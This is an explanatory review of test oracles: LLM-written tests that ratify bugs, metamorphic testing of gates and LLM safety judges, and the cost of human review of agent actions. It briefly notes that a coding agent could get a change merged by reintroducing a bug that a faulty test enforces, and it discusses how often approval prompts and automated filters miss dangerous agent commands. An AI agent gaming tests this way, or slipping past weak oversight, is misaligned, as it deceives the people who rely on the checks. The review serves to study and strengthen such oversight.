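| Specification | The written calendar rule | Fail | 35 |
| Existing code or tests | What the function returns now | Pass | 17 |
| The model's own knowledge | Nothing outside the model | Fail, if the model applies the rule correctly | 17 |
| A person | The criteria that person supplied | Fail, if the person knows the rule | 7 |
| Reference program | Another program's answer | Fail, unless it has the same fault | 5 |
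| Prior version | The last release's answer | Pass, if the fault is an old one | 2 |
| Implicit signs | The function ran without crashing | Pass | 0 |

Most of these sources have a counterpart in Barr and colleagues' survey. The model's own knowledge is new, since no earlier oracle could use it. Mughal and Bilal also widen "specification" to include ordinary language, such as a comment describing what a function should do, and 23 of the 35 specification studies use such text. No study is counted under implicit signs, partly because the selection rules excluded studies where a crash decided the verdict and the model only supplied inputs. Four studies use such signs in a supporting role.

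Saying that a language model is used as a judge therefore describes the mechanism but not the source of the verdict's authority. Of the 22 studies that use a judge, 9 rely mainly on the model's own knowledge, 8 on a specification, 3 on a person's criteria, 1 on existing code and 1 on a prior version. A judge that compares a cancellation with the airline's written policy relies on a specification. If the operator asks the same judge only whether the cancellation looks correct, the verdict relies on what the model learned in training. The operator's question doesn't count as a specification, because it doesn't describe the intended behaviour.

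A specification can still be wrong. Mughal and Bilal count any inspectable description of intended behaviour as a specification, even if a model wrote it. The machine-written rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue would presumably qualify. The company can read that rule and find the mistake, which nobody could do if the rule existed only in a model's weights.

Mughal and Bilal argue that the source of a verdict limits how far anyone can trust the verdict. By trust they mean how well someone could defend it, not how often it is right. A well-tested reference program may well make fewer errors than a careless specification. Mughal and Bilal say that their ordering of sources is conceptual and that they did not measure it. The review did not pool the studies' results because their benchmarks and measures differed too much.

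In 42 of the 83 studies, just over half, the oracle gives its verdict without using a specification. Such oracles are useful for the many programs that have no specification, but there is less to appeal to when someone challenges a verdict. Mughal and Bilal estimate that their automated screening missed about four eligible studies, and if all four used specifications, the share would drop just below half. Classifying the studies also takes some judgment, and two passes over the same studies agreed on the main source about 84% of the time. The counts cover research papers, and companies may use the techniques in quite different proportions.

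The review also suggests that researchers seldom measure whether a model's oracle catches faults, which is what an operator most needs to know. In 52 studies they compared the oracle with a known correct one, and in only 13 did they plant faults and check whether the oracle caught them. An assertion can closely resemble the correct one and still have the wrong expected value. Assertions too loose to catch faults, which lead to false passes, came up as a problem in 38 studies, while assertions so strict that they reject correct behaviour came up in 11. That difference may reflect what researchers look for more than how often each error happens.

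### Whether tests written from code ratify its bugs

An oracle that copies its expected answers from existing code can't catch a bug already in that code. A language model that reads the code before writing tests might do better, because it can also use general knowledge from outside the code. For a leap-year function that ignores the rule for centuries, the model may apply the correct calendar rule and expose the bug, or it may follow the code and write a test that wrongly expects true for 1900.

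Early evidence pointed to the second outcome. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) gave four models correct and faulty code from 24 Java projects. The models' assertions mostly captured what the code did, even where its developers had intended something else. Accuracy was up to 15% higher when the tests used developer-chosen names rather than automatically generated ones, presumably because good names convey some of what the developers intended.

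A later study, *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026), compared the two orders in which a coding agent might work, writing the code first or the tests first. Five models wrote solutions to standard programming tasks, and the researchers kept the faulty ones, except those that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests. For each task, they chose the fault that was hardest to expose. The models then wrote tests. A test caught the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's correct solution.

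Tests that a model wrote in a fresh session from the task description alone caught 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests it wrote in a conversation that already contained the faulty code. The drop appeared in all five models.

Further experiments point to the code itself as the cause. Adding the faulty code to the task description lowered detection by 13 percentage points on average. Removing the description as well, leaving only the code, lowered it by just 2 more points, which suggests that the models made little use of the description once they had an implementation. Instructions to reason step by step or to verify the tests didn't make up for the loss. On one benchmark, even deliberately vague descriptions without code led to detection rates 11 to 14 points higher than the full description with code.

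The explanation is less certain than the effect. *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024) reports that tests written from incorrect code also ran fewer of the program's lines, 86.5% compared with 96.8% for tests written from correct code. Konstantinou and colleagues found no such difference in their data, and the number of tests didn't account for the drop either. They infer that the assertions were worse but did not measure this.

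Tests written from the description alone gave the better of the two figures, but they still missed three quarters of the faults. A gate that relied on them would have let those programs through. Everyday bugs should be easier to catch, since the researchers selected for difficulty. The models were also mostly small and cheap, and stronger ones may do better on both measures.

In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a test can miss a fault. A test triggers a fault if it makes the program produce an incorrect output, and it detects the fault only if its assertion then rejects that output. For example, if a faulty `isLeapYear(1900)` wrongly returns true, a test that asserts true triggers the fault but does not detect it.

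On 6,066 faulty programs written by models, model-written test suites triggered 32–39% of the faults, depending on how the researchers assembled the suites, but detected only 1–2%. Most of the triggered faults went undetected because the expected answers were wrong or too weak. Writing the expected answers from the task description improved detection by around 6.6% on average, but most faults still went undetected. The two studies picked faults and built test suites differently, so we can conclude little from the gap between 1–2% here and 14% in the other.

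The share of code that tests run is therefore a poor reason for an operator to trust a gate. A test suite can run every line of a program and still pass every wrong result.

### What happens to such tests later

These experiments evaluate tests when the model writes them, but real projects keep their tests for years and run them against each new change. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) followed model-written tests through the history of SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large open-source projects.

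They took 145 changes that the projects had accepted and planted small faults in the changed code, such as a reversed comparison. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but another test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then wrote tests for the faulty version without seeing the original. Running each test on both versions gives four possible results.

| Result on faulty code | Result on original code | What the test does | Share of tests |
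|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | Enforces the fault | 8–17% |
| Fail | Pass | Reveals the fault | 2.4–4.8% |
| Pass | Pass | Doesn't distinguish the versions | 41–70% |
| Fail | Fail | Is wrong about both versions | 16–37% |

In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so an ordinary call with default settings raised an error. The model wrote a test requiring that error, so the test passes on the faulty code and fails once someone fixes it.

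If the project merges changes only when all tests pass, the same test first contributes to a false pass for the faulty code and later causes a false rejection of the fix. A coding agent could then get its change merged by putting the bug back.

Charoosaei and colleagues found that 83–91% of the fault-enforcing tests were still enforcing their faults at the end of the history they studied. In most of the remaining cases, developers had rewritten the code that contained the fault. The generated tests began to detect the fault in only 7 of 2,480 fault-test pairs, and in those cases a later change had made the code crash. The projects' own tests later caught the fault in 36% of the SciPy cases, but in only 6% of the Qiskit cases and 8% of the pandas cases.

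The researchers put the same fault back into each later version, so the persistence figures measure whether a test would go on accepting the fault if nobody removed it, not how long a real bug would have lasted. The faults were also artificial, and many of those the tests revealed were obvious.

The result is partly due to how such tests are usually generated. Most tools keep a generated test only if it passes on the current code. If the code is faulty, this rule discards the tests that would have revealed the fault. Charoosaei and colleagues asked the model to revise each test up to six times until it passed, but they kept the tests that still failed, which is the only reason their results include any fault-revealing tests. Instead of discarding a failing test, a tool could report it to a developer as a possible bug.

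### Tests written from business requirements

If seeing the code is the problem, one obvious remedy is to withhold it. Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, tried this with ten real bugs from a Java library. They compared the code before and after each fix and wrote a plain-language requirement describing the intended behaviour. Five models then wrote oracles from the requirement and the names needed to make the code compile, without seeing the implementation or any examples.

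Ma and Eisty compared the models' answers with an oracle they had written from the requirement and with the behaviour of the code. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, matched the oracle on 89% of test cases and the code on 86%. Three of the other four models also matched the oracle more often than the code, while Gemma-3n matched the code very slightly more often.

The gap of 3 points is close to the maximum of about 4, because the two standards gave the same answer on about 96% of the cases. Its direction fits the other studies, where models also tended to endorse whatever they were shown. This is only weak support, though, because it rests on ten bugs from one library.

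The 89% is compatible with the 25% that Konstantinou and colleagues report for tests written without code. Ma and Eisty counted agreement over many test cases, including easy ones unrelated to the bug, while Konstantinou and colleagues counted whether a whole set of tests exposed one deliberately difficult fault. An oracle can be right on nine cases in ten and still be wrong on the one that would expose the fault. In Ma and Eisty's data, every model did badly on a bug that required choosing a number format by counting digits.

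Ma and Eisty wrote the requirements after seeing each fix, so they knew which behaviour had gone wrong and could make sure to describe it. A manager who writes a requirement before anyone has found the bug may leave that case out, and a model working from the requirement then has to guess the correct behaviour.

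## Metamorphic testing: checking without a known right answer

A tester who doesn't know what a program should output for one input may still know how its outputs for two inputs should compare. On a map of two-way streets, for example, the shortest route from A to B is as long as the shortest route from B to A. If a program returns 34 km for one direction and 31 km for the other, at least one answer is wrong, and the tester can see this without knowing the shortest route. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) turned such comparisons into a general method.

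Chen and colleagues build new tests from tests that have passed, from which testers usually learn nothing more. In one example, a program looks for a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part it still has to search. A bug makes it skip an entry whenever it moves to the upper half. In the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, the program correctly finds 25 in sixth place. So its neighbors, 18 and 40, should be in fifth and seventh place, but the program finds neither when the tester searches for them.

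In general, the tester chooses a source input, derives a follow-up input from it, runs the program on both, and checks whether the outputs stand in the expected relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a metamorphic relation for a program f as an implication:

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

The test fails if the inputs satisfy Rᵢ but the outputs don't satisfy Rₒ.

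### The sine example

The usual textbook case, which Segura, Sánchez and colleagues also use in their survey, is the identity sin(x) = sin(π − x). As a metamorphic relation for a program f that should compute sines, it becomes

x₂ = π − x₁ ⇒ f(x₂) = f(x₁)

Suppose a programmer approximates sin(x) by x − x³/6, which is accurate only when x is small. For x = 1 the program returns 0.833. The follow-up input is π − 1, or about 2.142, and the program returns 0.505. The two outputs should be equal, so the program is faulty. The tester can tell this without knowing that the right answer to both is 0.841, but the mismatch doesn't show which output is wrong. In this case both are wrong, though the second is much further off.

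A program that returns 0 for every input satisfies the relation for every x, because 0 = 0. Checking it against a single known value, sin(π/2) = 1, reveals the error. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014), in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, call this method "special case testing" and consider its use very limited, since it works only where testers already know the answer.

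A program that always returns 1 passes both tests. Adding the relation sin(−x) = −sin(x) catches it, because the program returns 1 where the relation requires −1. But a program that computes the cube of the sine satisfies both relations and correctly returns 1 for π/2, yet returns 0.125 instead of 0.5 for π/6. Each relation is only a necessary condition for correctness. In the terms defined earlier, a valid relation gives a complete oracle, which never rejects a correct program, but rarely a sound one.

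### Two kinds of relation for a payment gate

Suppose a gate should reject any single payment above 1,000. An agent proposes to pay a firm 600 with the note "Invoice 114, cleaning in June", and the gate allows it. If the tester rewords the note as "June cleaning, invoice 114", the verdict should stay the same. If the tester instead raises the amount to 1,400, the verdict should change to reject. Here is how five gates would do on these two tests.

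| Gate | Same verdict after rewording? | Allow becomes reject at 1,400? |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the limit correctly | Yes | Yes |
| Allows everything | Yes | No |
| Rejects everything | Yes | No |
| Applies the limit, but the note's wording can sway it | Not always | Yes |
| Has a limit of 1,200 by mistake | Yes | Yes |

A gate that allows everything passes every rewording test, for the same reason that the all-zero program passes the sine relation. To expose it, the tester needs tests in which the decision should change. Those tests alone would miss a gate that rejects honest payments because of their phrasing, so both kinds are necessary. The gate with the wrong limit passes both tests because 1,400 exceeds both the correct limit and the wrong one. A follow-up payment of 1,001 would catch it.

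Each test also has to leave the gate's memory as it was before the test. If the gate enforces a daily total of 1,000, it will correctly reject the reworded payment of 600 because the original payment already used 600 of the limit. A tester who forgot to reset the total would report a fault that doesn't exist. Chen and colleagues similarly warn that tests on a live system shouldn't modify its database. A tester can usually get the gate's decision without letting the payment go through.

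In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) applied both kinds of test to judges that decide whether an agent's conduct was safe under a written policy. They kept the record of conduct fixed and changed the policy. Some edits only rephrased the policy, for instance by moving an exception to the front, and three annotators certified that the meaning was the same. These edits changed up to 9.1% of the verdicts of four small judges, beyond the changes that came from asking the same question again. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32–71% of verdicts, nearly always from unsafe to safe.

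Weng and colleagues conclude that the judges respond about equally to both kinds of edit, which seems too harsh given those figures. Still, an operator wouldn't want one verdict in eleven to depend on where an exception appears. GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger judge, showed no excess changes from rephrasing. But a judge that ignored the policy entirely wouldn't either, so the study also needed the lenient version.

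### Who chooses the relation

A metamorphic test gets its authority from whoever decided that the relation should hold. A tester who expects the same verdict after rewording is claiming that the company's policy treats both wordings the same. If the tester changes "refund for late delivery" to "compensation for late delivery", and the policy caps compensation at 200 but sets no separate cap on refunds, a correct gate would change its verdict on a payment of 600 and the test would wrongly report a fault.

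The sine relation has a proof that anyone can look up. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) argues that this is unusual, because people mostly guess relations, mine them from data or crowd-source them. The paper treats optimization as a rare exception because optimization theory provides many proven relations. For example, adding a constraint to a cost-minimisation problem can't lower the minimum cost. Far fewer relations can be proved for a refund policy, so most will rest on someone's reading of the text.

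That reader may be a model, as in Synedrion, a system described in the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026). One AI agent derives counterexamples from tax statutes, and other agents use the counterexamples to correct tax software. The statutes are the authority, but a model decides what follows from them. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tests how judges respond to small edits in scientific claims. Models write and check the edits, but people decide which way the verdict should move. If a model decided that too, the test would measure only whether two models agree.

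### How many faults the relations catch

Liu and colleagues tested how close a set of relations can come to a true oracle. They chose five Java programs of 153 to 929 lines that performed tasks such as multiplying matrices and packing items into several knapsacks. University students with no professional testing experience had three hours of training and then 90 minutes per program to think of relations. They proposed 110 distinct relations, and their trainers rejected 11 as invalid.

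The researchers then generated 4,733 faulty versions of the programs, each with one small planted fault. As a lower benchmark, they counted how many faults random inputs revealed by making the program crash. As an upper benchmark, they compared the faulty program's outputs with those of the correct program. Each method had about 1,000 test runs. The score for a set of relations is the share of the gap between the benchmarks that it closes:

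score = (faults found by relations − faults found by crashes) / (faults found by the oracle − faults found by crashes)

If crashes revealed 200 faults and the oracle 700, relations that revealed 650 would score 0.9. All the students' relations for a program, used together, scored between 0.96 and 1.18. Scores could exceed 1 because the follow-up inputs sometimes revealed faults that the oracle's random inputs didn't.

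Single relations varied much more in effectiveness. Of the 99 valid ones, 19 closed at least 90% of the gap on their own, and 14 closed less than 10%. On average, three to six randomly chosen relations were enough to close 90%. The relations also exposed three real faults in the published code of two of the programs. The researchers had to fix these faults before they could start the experiment.

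These results are impressive for beginners, but the conditions were favourable. The programs had clear mathematical specifications, the faults were planted, and trainers who knew the specifications well removed the bad relations. An operator testing a gate against a vague policy might not notice that one relation in ten is wrong.

### How many relations are enough

The figure of three to six probably doesn't apply to gates. If a policy has a dozen rules, no relation about amounts will reveal that the gate omits the rule about recipients. Each rule needs at least one test in which breaking that rule should change the verdict.

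The variety of the relations also seems to matter more than their number. Liu and colleagues asked four assessors to group similar relations together, then compared sets drawn from different groups with sets of the same size drawn at random. In 14 of the 20 combinations of assessor and program, the varied sets caught significantly more faults and did so more consistently.

Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing*, point out that nobody can list all the properties a program must have, so no set of relations can cover them all. They propose a more modest standard: the tester uses each source input with at least k relations that place different requirements on the outputs. Testing every sample payment with both a reworded note and an excessive amount would meet this standard for k = 2. In experiments on seven programs, test sets that scored higher on their measure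 usually caught more faults.

*Metamorphic Coverage* (2025) proposes another measure, which rates a relation by the code that runs for only one of the two paired inputs. Raising the amount would score well on a gate written in code, because the larger amount triggers the lines that reject a payment. Rewording a note that the code never reads would score zero. The measure is less useful for a judge, because a language model runs much the same code whatever the input.

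Some faults may be easier to find by changing something other than the input. *Intramorphic Testing* (Rigger and Su, 2022) keeps the input and changes the program. For instance, reversing the comparison in a sorting program should reverse its output. A tester with access to a gate's code could raise its limit on single payments to 2,000 and replay old payments, none of which should change from allow to reject. *Retromorphic Testing* (Yu, Mang and colleagues, 2023) instead passes the output to a second program that should recover the input, as arcsine does for sine within a suitable range. In its example, a Fourier transform with a wrong constant still satisfied the relation that adding 1 to the first input should add 1 to every output, but the inverse transform failed to recover the original input. This approach suits conversions better than gates, because a gate's allow or reject decision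 doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct the payment.

### When a relation only roughly holds

Even the sine relation holds only approximately on a computer, because the computer rounds π and the results. The tester has to allow a small difference, and in less well-defined systems it can be hard to decide how much to allow.

Adigun, Eisele and Felderer (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations*, flew two simulated drones along separate paths and back. With no obstacles, each drone's outbound and return flights should take about the same time, and the researchers allowed a difference of 3 seconds. In one run, a drone was slow to register that it had reached a waypoint, and the times differed by about 7 seconds. The researchers attributed this to overload, widened the tolerance to 10 seconds and had no more failures. But a drone with a real fault that delays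 it by 7 seconds would now pass. Choosing the tolerance involves the same trade-off between false passes and false rejections as choosing a judge's threshold.

Relations about language are looser still. A typical one is that replacing a word with a synonym shouldn't change the answer, which fails when the synonym doesn't quite fit. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 papers and ran 36 of them on three language models, in about 560,000 tests. On average, 18% of the tests resulted in a violation. The researchers checked 937 violations by hand and found that only about 60% were real faults. They attribute most of the false alarms to the method's limits on natural language, and earlier work on other language software had similar false-alarm rates. A developer looking for bugs can tolerate that error rate, but a gate that blocked an action on every violation could annoy a lot of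 customers.

Stricter relations help avoid false reports. *LGMT* (2026) derives its relations from formal logic, and an audit of sampled reports suggests that few were false, although the method needs inputs with a logical form. Agents can also take different actions on different runs of the same request, so *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines relations for whole agent runs and uses statistical verdicts, including "inconclusive".

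### A relation that runs as a gate

In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) use a metamorphic relation while the agent is working to decide whether it may rely on a tool's result. Some online databases ignore a filter they don't recognise and return a plausible but wrong count with no error message. Dip and colleagues found this or a similar silent fault in 11 of the 15 public research services they probed.

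Suppose an agent asks how many samples are both human and from the liver. The software that runs the agent's tool calls sends two extra queries and checks that

count(human and liver) + count(human and not liver) = count(human)

If 30 of 120 human samples come from the liver, a correct service returns 30 for liver samples and 90 for the rest, which add up to 120. A service that ignores the liver filter returns 120 for both, which add up to 240. If the check fails, the software repeats it once. If it fails again, the software withholds the count. Unless the agent finds another count that passes, the final answer is that the number can't be determined.

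Seven open-weight models gave wrong answers in 74.0% of runs with planted faults, and the gate reduced this to 1.7%. Merely warning the agent that the result had failed the check left 70.1% wrong, because agents usually reported the number anyway. Blocking without the relation did no better. When a judge decided what to block without seeing the extra counts, 70.8% of answers were wrong, compared with 6.1% when it saw them.

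The gate mostly replaced wrong answers with no answer, and correct answers under faults fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. It also did worse on six new fault types the researchers wrote after finalizing the design. One made the service match word stems instead of whole words, which produces wrong counts that still add up, so the check never caught it. Over 216 tasks with the new faults, the gate withheld 79 wrong counts and 43 correct ones. A failed check shows only that at least one of the three counts is wrong, and the count the agent asked for may still be correct.

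The equation also assumes that every record has a value for the filter. A sample with no recorded tissue might be missing from both counts on the left, and a correct service would then fail the test. On nine real services whose documentation the researchers had altered to misname a filter, the full system cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3%. But just checking the filter's name against the service's published list cut them to 21.0%, so the relation may add little where a written specification covers the fault.

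## Studies of human checking and what it costs

When no automated oracle covers a case, a person has to judge the output. Barr and colleagues treat people as the last source of oracle information because they may know expectations, norms and facts about the field that nobody has put into a form a program can use.

People also notice problems that nobody thought to specify. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, an essay on training testers, gives the example of a program that correctly adds 2 and 2 but takes ten hours to do it. An automated test that compares only the answer would pass the program, but most people would see that something is wrong. According to the essay, a person who follows a detailed script exactly would miss the problem too.

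This kind of judgment takes time. Barr and colleagues divide the cost into how many outputs a person must check and how hard each one is to check. Roughly,

checking time = number of outputs × average time per output

### Fewer outputs

A branch is one of the ways a program can go at a decision point, and test generators usually try to run as many branches as possible. The simplest generators look for a separate test for each branch, so a program with 44 branches can leave someone with 44 outputs to check. *Reducing Oracle Cost in Search Based Test Data Generation* (Harman, Kim and colleagues) compares three ways to reduce that number on five programs. The most effective one first generates a pool of up to 500 tests. It then picks the test that runs the most branches, followed by the test that adds the most new ones, and continues until the chosen tests run every branch that the pool does.

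For a program that checks ISBNs, a single test ran about 97% of the 44 branches, because the program processes its input in a loop and can take a different branch on each pass. All three methods produced smaller test sets than the usual approach with no real loss of coverage. The researchers counted tests but didn't measure how long people took to check them or how many faults the smaller sets would reveal. The output of a test that runs many branches may be harder to judge than that of a simple test.

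Some loss of coverage may be worth accepting to save checking time. Harman and colleagues suggest that a tester might prefer 30 tests that cover 85% of the branches to 1,000 tests that cover 90%. If each output takes 30 seconds to check, the smaller set takes 15 minutes and the larger set takes more than eight hours.

Individual tests can be shorter too. Random generators often produce long sequences of calls, most of them irrelevant to the test's purpose. Barr and colleagues describe tools that delete the irrelevant ones, so the person has less to read.

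### Outputs that are easier to check

Automatically generated test inputs often look like nonsense. McMinn, Stevenson and Harman pointed out in *Reducing qualitative human oracle costs associated with automatically generated test data* (2010) that people take longer to check tests with such inputs. A tool can find more realistic inputs by starting from examples that people wrote, collecting text from web pages or copying how existing code uses the program.

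Afshan (2013), in *Search-Based Generation of Human Readable Test Data*, used a statistical language model to score how closely a string resembles natural words. After the generator found an input that ran the desired branch, it kept altering the input to raise this score. Paid crowd workers then read a description of one of 17 Java methods and typed the output it should give for each input. Afshan collected 250 answers per method for inputs generated with the language model and 250 for inputs generated without it. The readable inputs significantly reduced the average time for 10 of the 17 methods and improved accuracy for 3. The table shows the 3 methods with improved accuracy and two others.

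| What the method does | Time, arbitrary input | Time, readable input | Correct, arbitrary input | Correct, readable input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces characters not allowed in a class name | 40.3 s | 15.1 s | 75% | 97% |
| Puts a name in lower case and removes some punctuation | 42.7 s | 20.4 s | 59% | 90% |
| Joins words separated by underscores | 33.6 s | 16.4 s | 59% | 90% |
| Capitalises the first letter | 16.6 s | 14.1 s | 80% | 74% |
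| Checks whether an email address is valid | 7.5 s | 9.8 s | 90% | 72% |

The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance. Checking capitalisation requires looking at only the first character, so it hardly matters if the rest is nonsense. An obviously absurd email address may be easier to reject than one that looks nearly right. When a program did the comparing, the readable inputs revealed about as many planted faults as the arbitrary ones.

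Afshan discarded workers who got fewer than half their answers right, which somewhat inflates the accuracy figures. The workers also had to produce the answer themselves, whereas a tester more often sees the program's answer and decides whether to accept it, which takes less effort and could well lead to more mistakes. In a second experiment, Afshan started the generator from inputs that people had supplied. Checking became significantly faster for 9 of 14 programs and more accurate for 2, but the effect was reversed for some kinds of program.

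### What a report leaves out

Summaries can save even more time if they contain what the checker needs. In *On Introducing Automatic Test Case Generation in Practice*, Brunetto, Denaro and colleagues (2021) worked with a medium-sized Italian company on software that handles orders and invoices. Their tool generated tests and reported how each step changed the screen and the database. The company's test plan had 408 checks that applied to these tests, such as whether saving an invoice adds the right record. The reports contained enough information to settle 310 of these checks.

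For the other 98, or 24%, someone had to rerun the test to check the result. In 53 of these cases the report omitted the relevant data, most often the contents of an on-screen table, which the researchers had left out to keep the reports from getting too long. In the remaining 45 the effect was outside the screen and the database, such as an email that the software should have sent. The 24% comes from one application and one report format, but anyone who shortens a report to save the reader time faces the same choice between a shorter report and a more complete one.

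A prompt that asks a person to approve an agent's action also gives only a short description of that action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information (a few cases involved both). For example, a prompt might show only `python3 setup.py`, a routine-looking command that could install a program or delete a folder, depending on what the script contains. The prompt is the same in both cases, so reading it more carefully wouldn't help, and Ferrando's result about monitors that receive the same observations applies to people too.

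### 400 requests a day

Suppose an agent makes 400 requests a day and a person spends 30 seconds on each. That takes 12,000 seconds, or 3 hours 20 minutes. If an automated filter sends on only one request in ten, the person needs just 20 minutes, but the filter now decides the other 360. The person can't catch a violation that the filter never sends on, so

share of violations caught = share sent on × share of those that the person catches

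If the filter forwards 80% of violations to the person, who catches 90% of them, together they catch 72%. Whether that is better than having the person check everything depends on how well people check 400 requests in a row.

Approval rates don't show whether reviewers catch bad requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%, which the company takes as a sign that many users click without reading. But if 4 of 400 requests are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of the 400. A reviewer who approves 97% might have rejected 12 harmless requests and approved all 4 bad ones.

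Users also rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, so they don't approve everything by reflex. But someone may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so these rejections are weak evidence that users would spot a dangerous command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which interviewed and surveyed software practitioners, found that how closely they watch an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and how much time and energy they have.

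Many users have stopped reviewing individual actions. About half of users who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a standing rule that approves some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts turned off. In those sessions, a person decided only once, before knowing what the agent would propose.

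### Do reviewers notice a bad request?

To measure how well people catch bad requests, researchers have to plant some and count how many people reject them. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic's automated filter blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

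The human catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is an obvious explanation for the drop, but people who click through quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts.

Testers rejected only 6 commands that the filter allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. Human review would have added almost nothing to the filter in this experiment. Anthropic was studying its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own code, where they would have had more to lose. Still, ownership would need to have a very large effect to close a gap of 75 percentage points.

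People did much better in a browser game described in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026). Players approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure, and made about 409,000 decisions. The average player missed one threat in three. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands.

About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew to look for them. Each session in Anthropic's experiment had one dangerous command, and nobody had warned the testers. The two studies also used different commands and different people, so we can't attribute the whole gap to frequency and warning, but people are probably more likely to notice a bad request when bad requests are common. If so, a filter that passes mainly suspicious requests to a person could make that person better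 at judging them.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion as Anthropic's experiment but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the filter. A model graded the harm. Users had mostly chosen which mode to work in, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

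In August 2026 Anthropic made the filter the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. The software goes back to prompting the user for approval after the filter blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, the filter missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to.

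In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) draw on research into automation more generally to argue that long use of AI systems also erodes the skills people need to oversee them. If they are right, a reviewer who sees only one request in ten may gradually become less familiar with ordinary requests, and so less able to notice an odd one.

### When reviewers disagree about the rule

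More reviewers can help with lapses of attention. If three people each miss a bad request 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote misses it about 10% of the time. Reviewing 400 requests this way would take 10 hours of work a day. The mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, since an uninformative prompt would mislead all three.

A vote is much less useful when the reviewers disagree about what the rule should be. Two reviewers can read the booking correctly and still disagree about how to treat the passenger who upgraded to business class five minutes before cancelling. A third reviewer can break the tie, but only someone with authority over the airline's policy can decide which interpretation of the rule applies.

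Engineers disagree about software for similar reasons. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* lists eight kinds of expectation that testers appeal to, including consistency with past behaviour, with documentation and with what users want. These expectations can conflict. Suppose the documentation has always said that refunds are rounded down to whole dollars, but the software paid the cents until a new release started rounding. One engineer reports the change as a fault, while another thinks the old release was wrong.

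Users' needs sometimes conflict, and asking more users wouldn't remove the conflict. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025) describes tests at Meta that simulate communities of users, where the oracle for one user may contradict the oracle for another. For instance, a person who blocks a contact wants the contact's messages to stop, but the contact wants them to arrive.

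Barr and colleagues mention a philosophical view on which human oracles are always right, because correctness is a subjective human assessment. On that view, both airline reviewers are right by their own standards, so it doesn't determine whether the gate should approve or refuse the refund. The same problem affects the human labels researchers use to score judges.

An operator could turn reviewers' explanations of their decisions into a written rule. This is worth doing, but the rule may not match what the reviewers do. The essay on teaching describes experiments in which people sorted items into categories and gave a reason for each choice. They would state a rule that they had recently broken and would soon break again, and an item's similarity to earlier ones predicted their choices better than the stated rule did. If reviewers of agent actions behave the same way, a gate built from their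 explanations will sometimes reject actions they would have approved, and the operator will have to decide whether to follow the rule or the reviewers.

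## Observation of test suites in use: flaky tests and faulty tests

Test suites can give unreliable results, even though they don't get careless after 50 requests as a human reviewer can. Some tests are flaky, meaning that they pass on one run and fail on the next although nobody has changed the code, and others are faulty and give the same wrong result every time. Researchers have studied both problems mainly by examining tests already in use in companies, open-source projects and benchmarks.

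### Why the same code can pass and then fail

In *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (2014), Luo, Hariri and colleagues searched the histories of Apache's open-source projects for changes that fixed intermittent test failures. They examined 201 fixes from 51 projects and could classify the cause of 161. The table lists five of the causes.

| Cause | What varies between runs | Fixes |
|---|---|---|
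| Waiting | How long an operation takes, when the test doesn't wait for it to finish | 74 |
| Concurrency | The order in which simultaneous parts of the program take their steps | 32 |
| Test order | What other tests have left behind | 19 |
| Network | Whether a connection works, and how fast | 10 |
| Randomness | The random values that the test or program draws | 4 |

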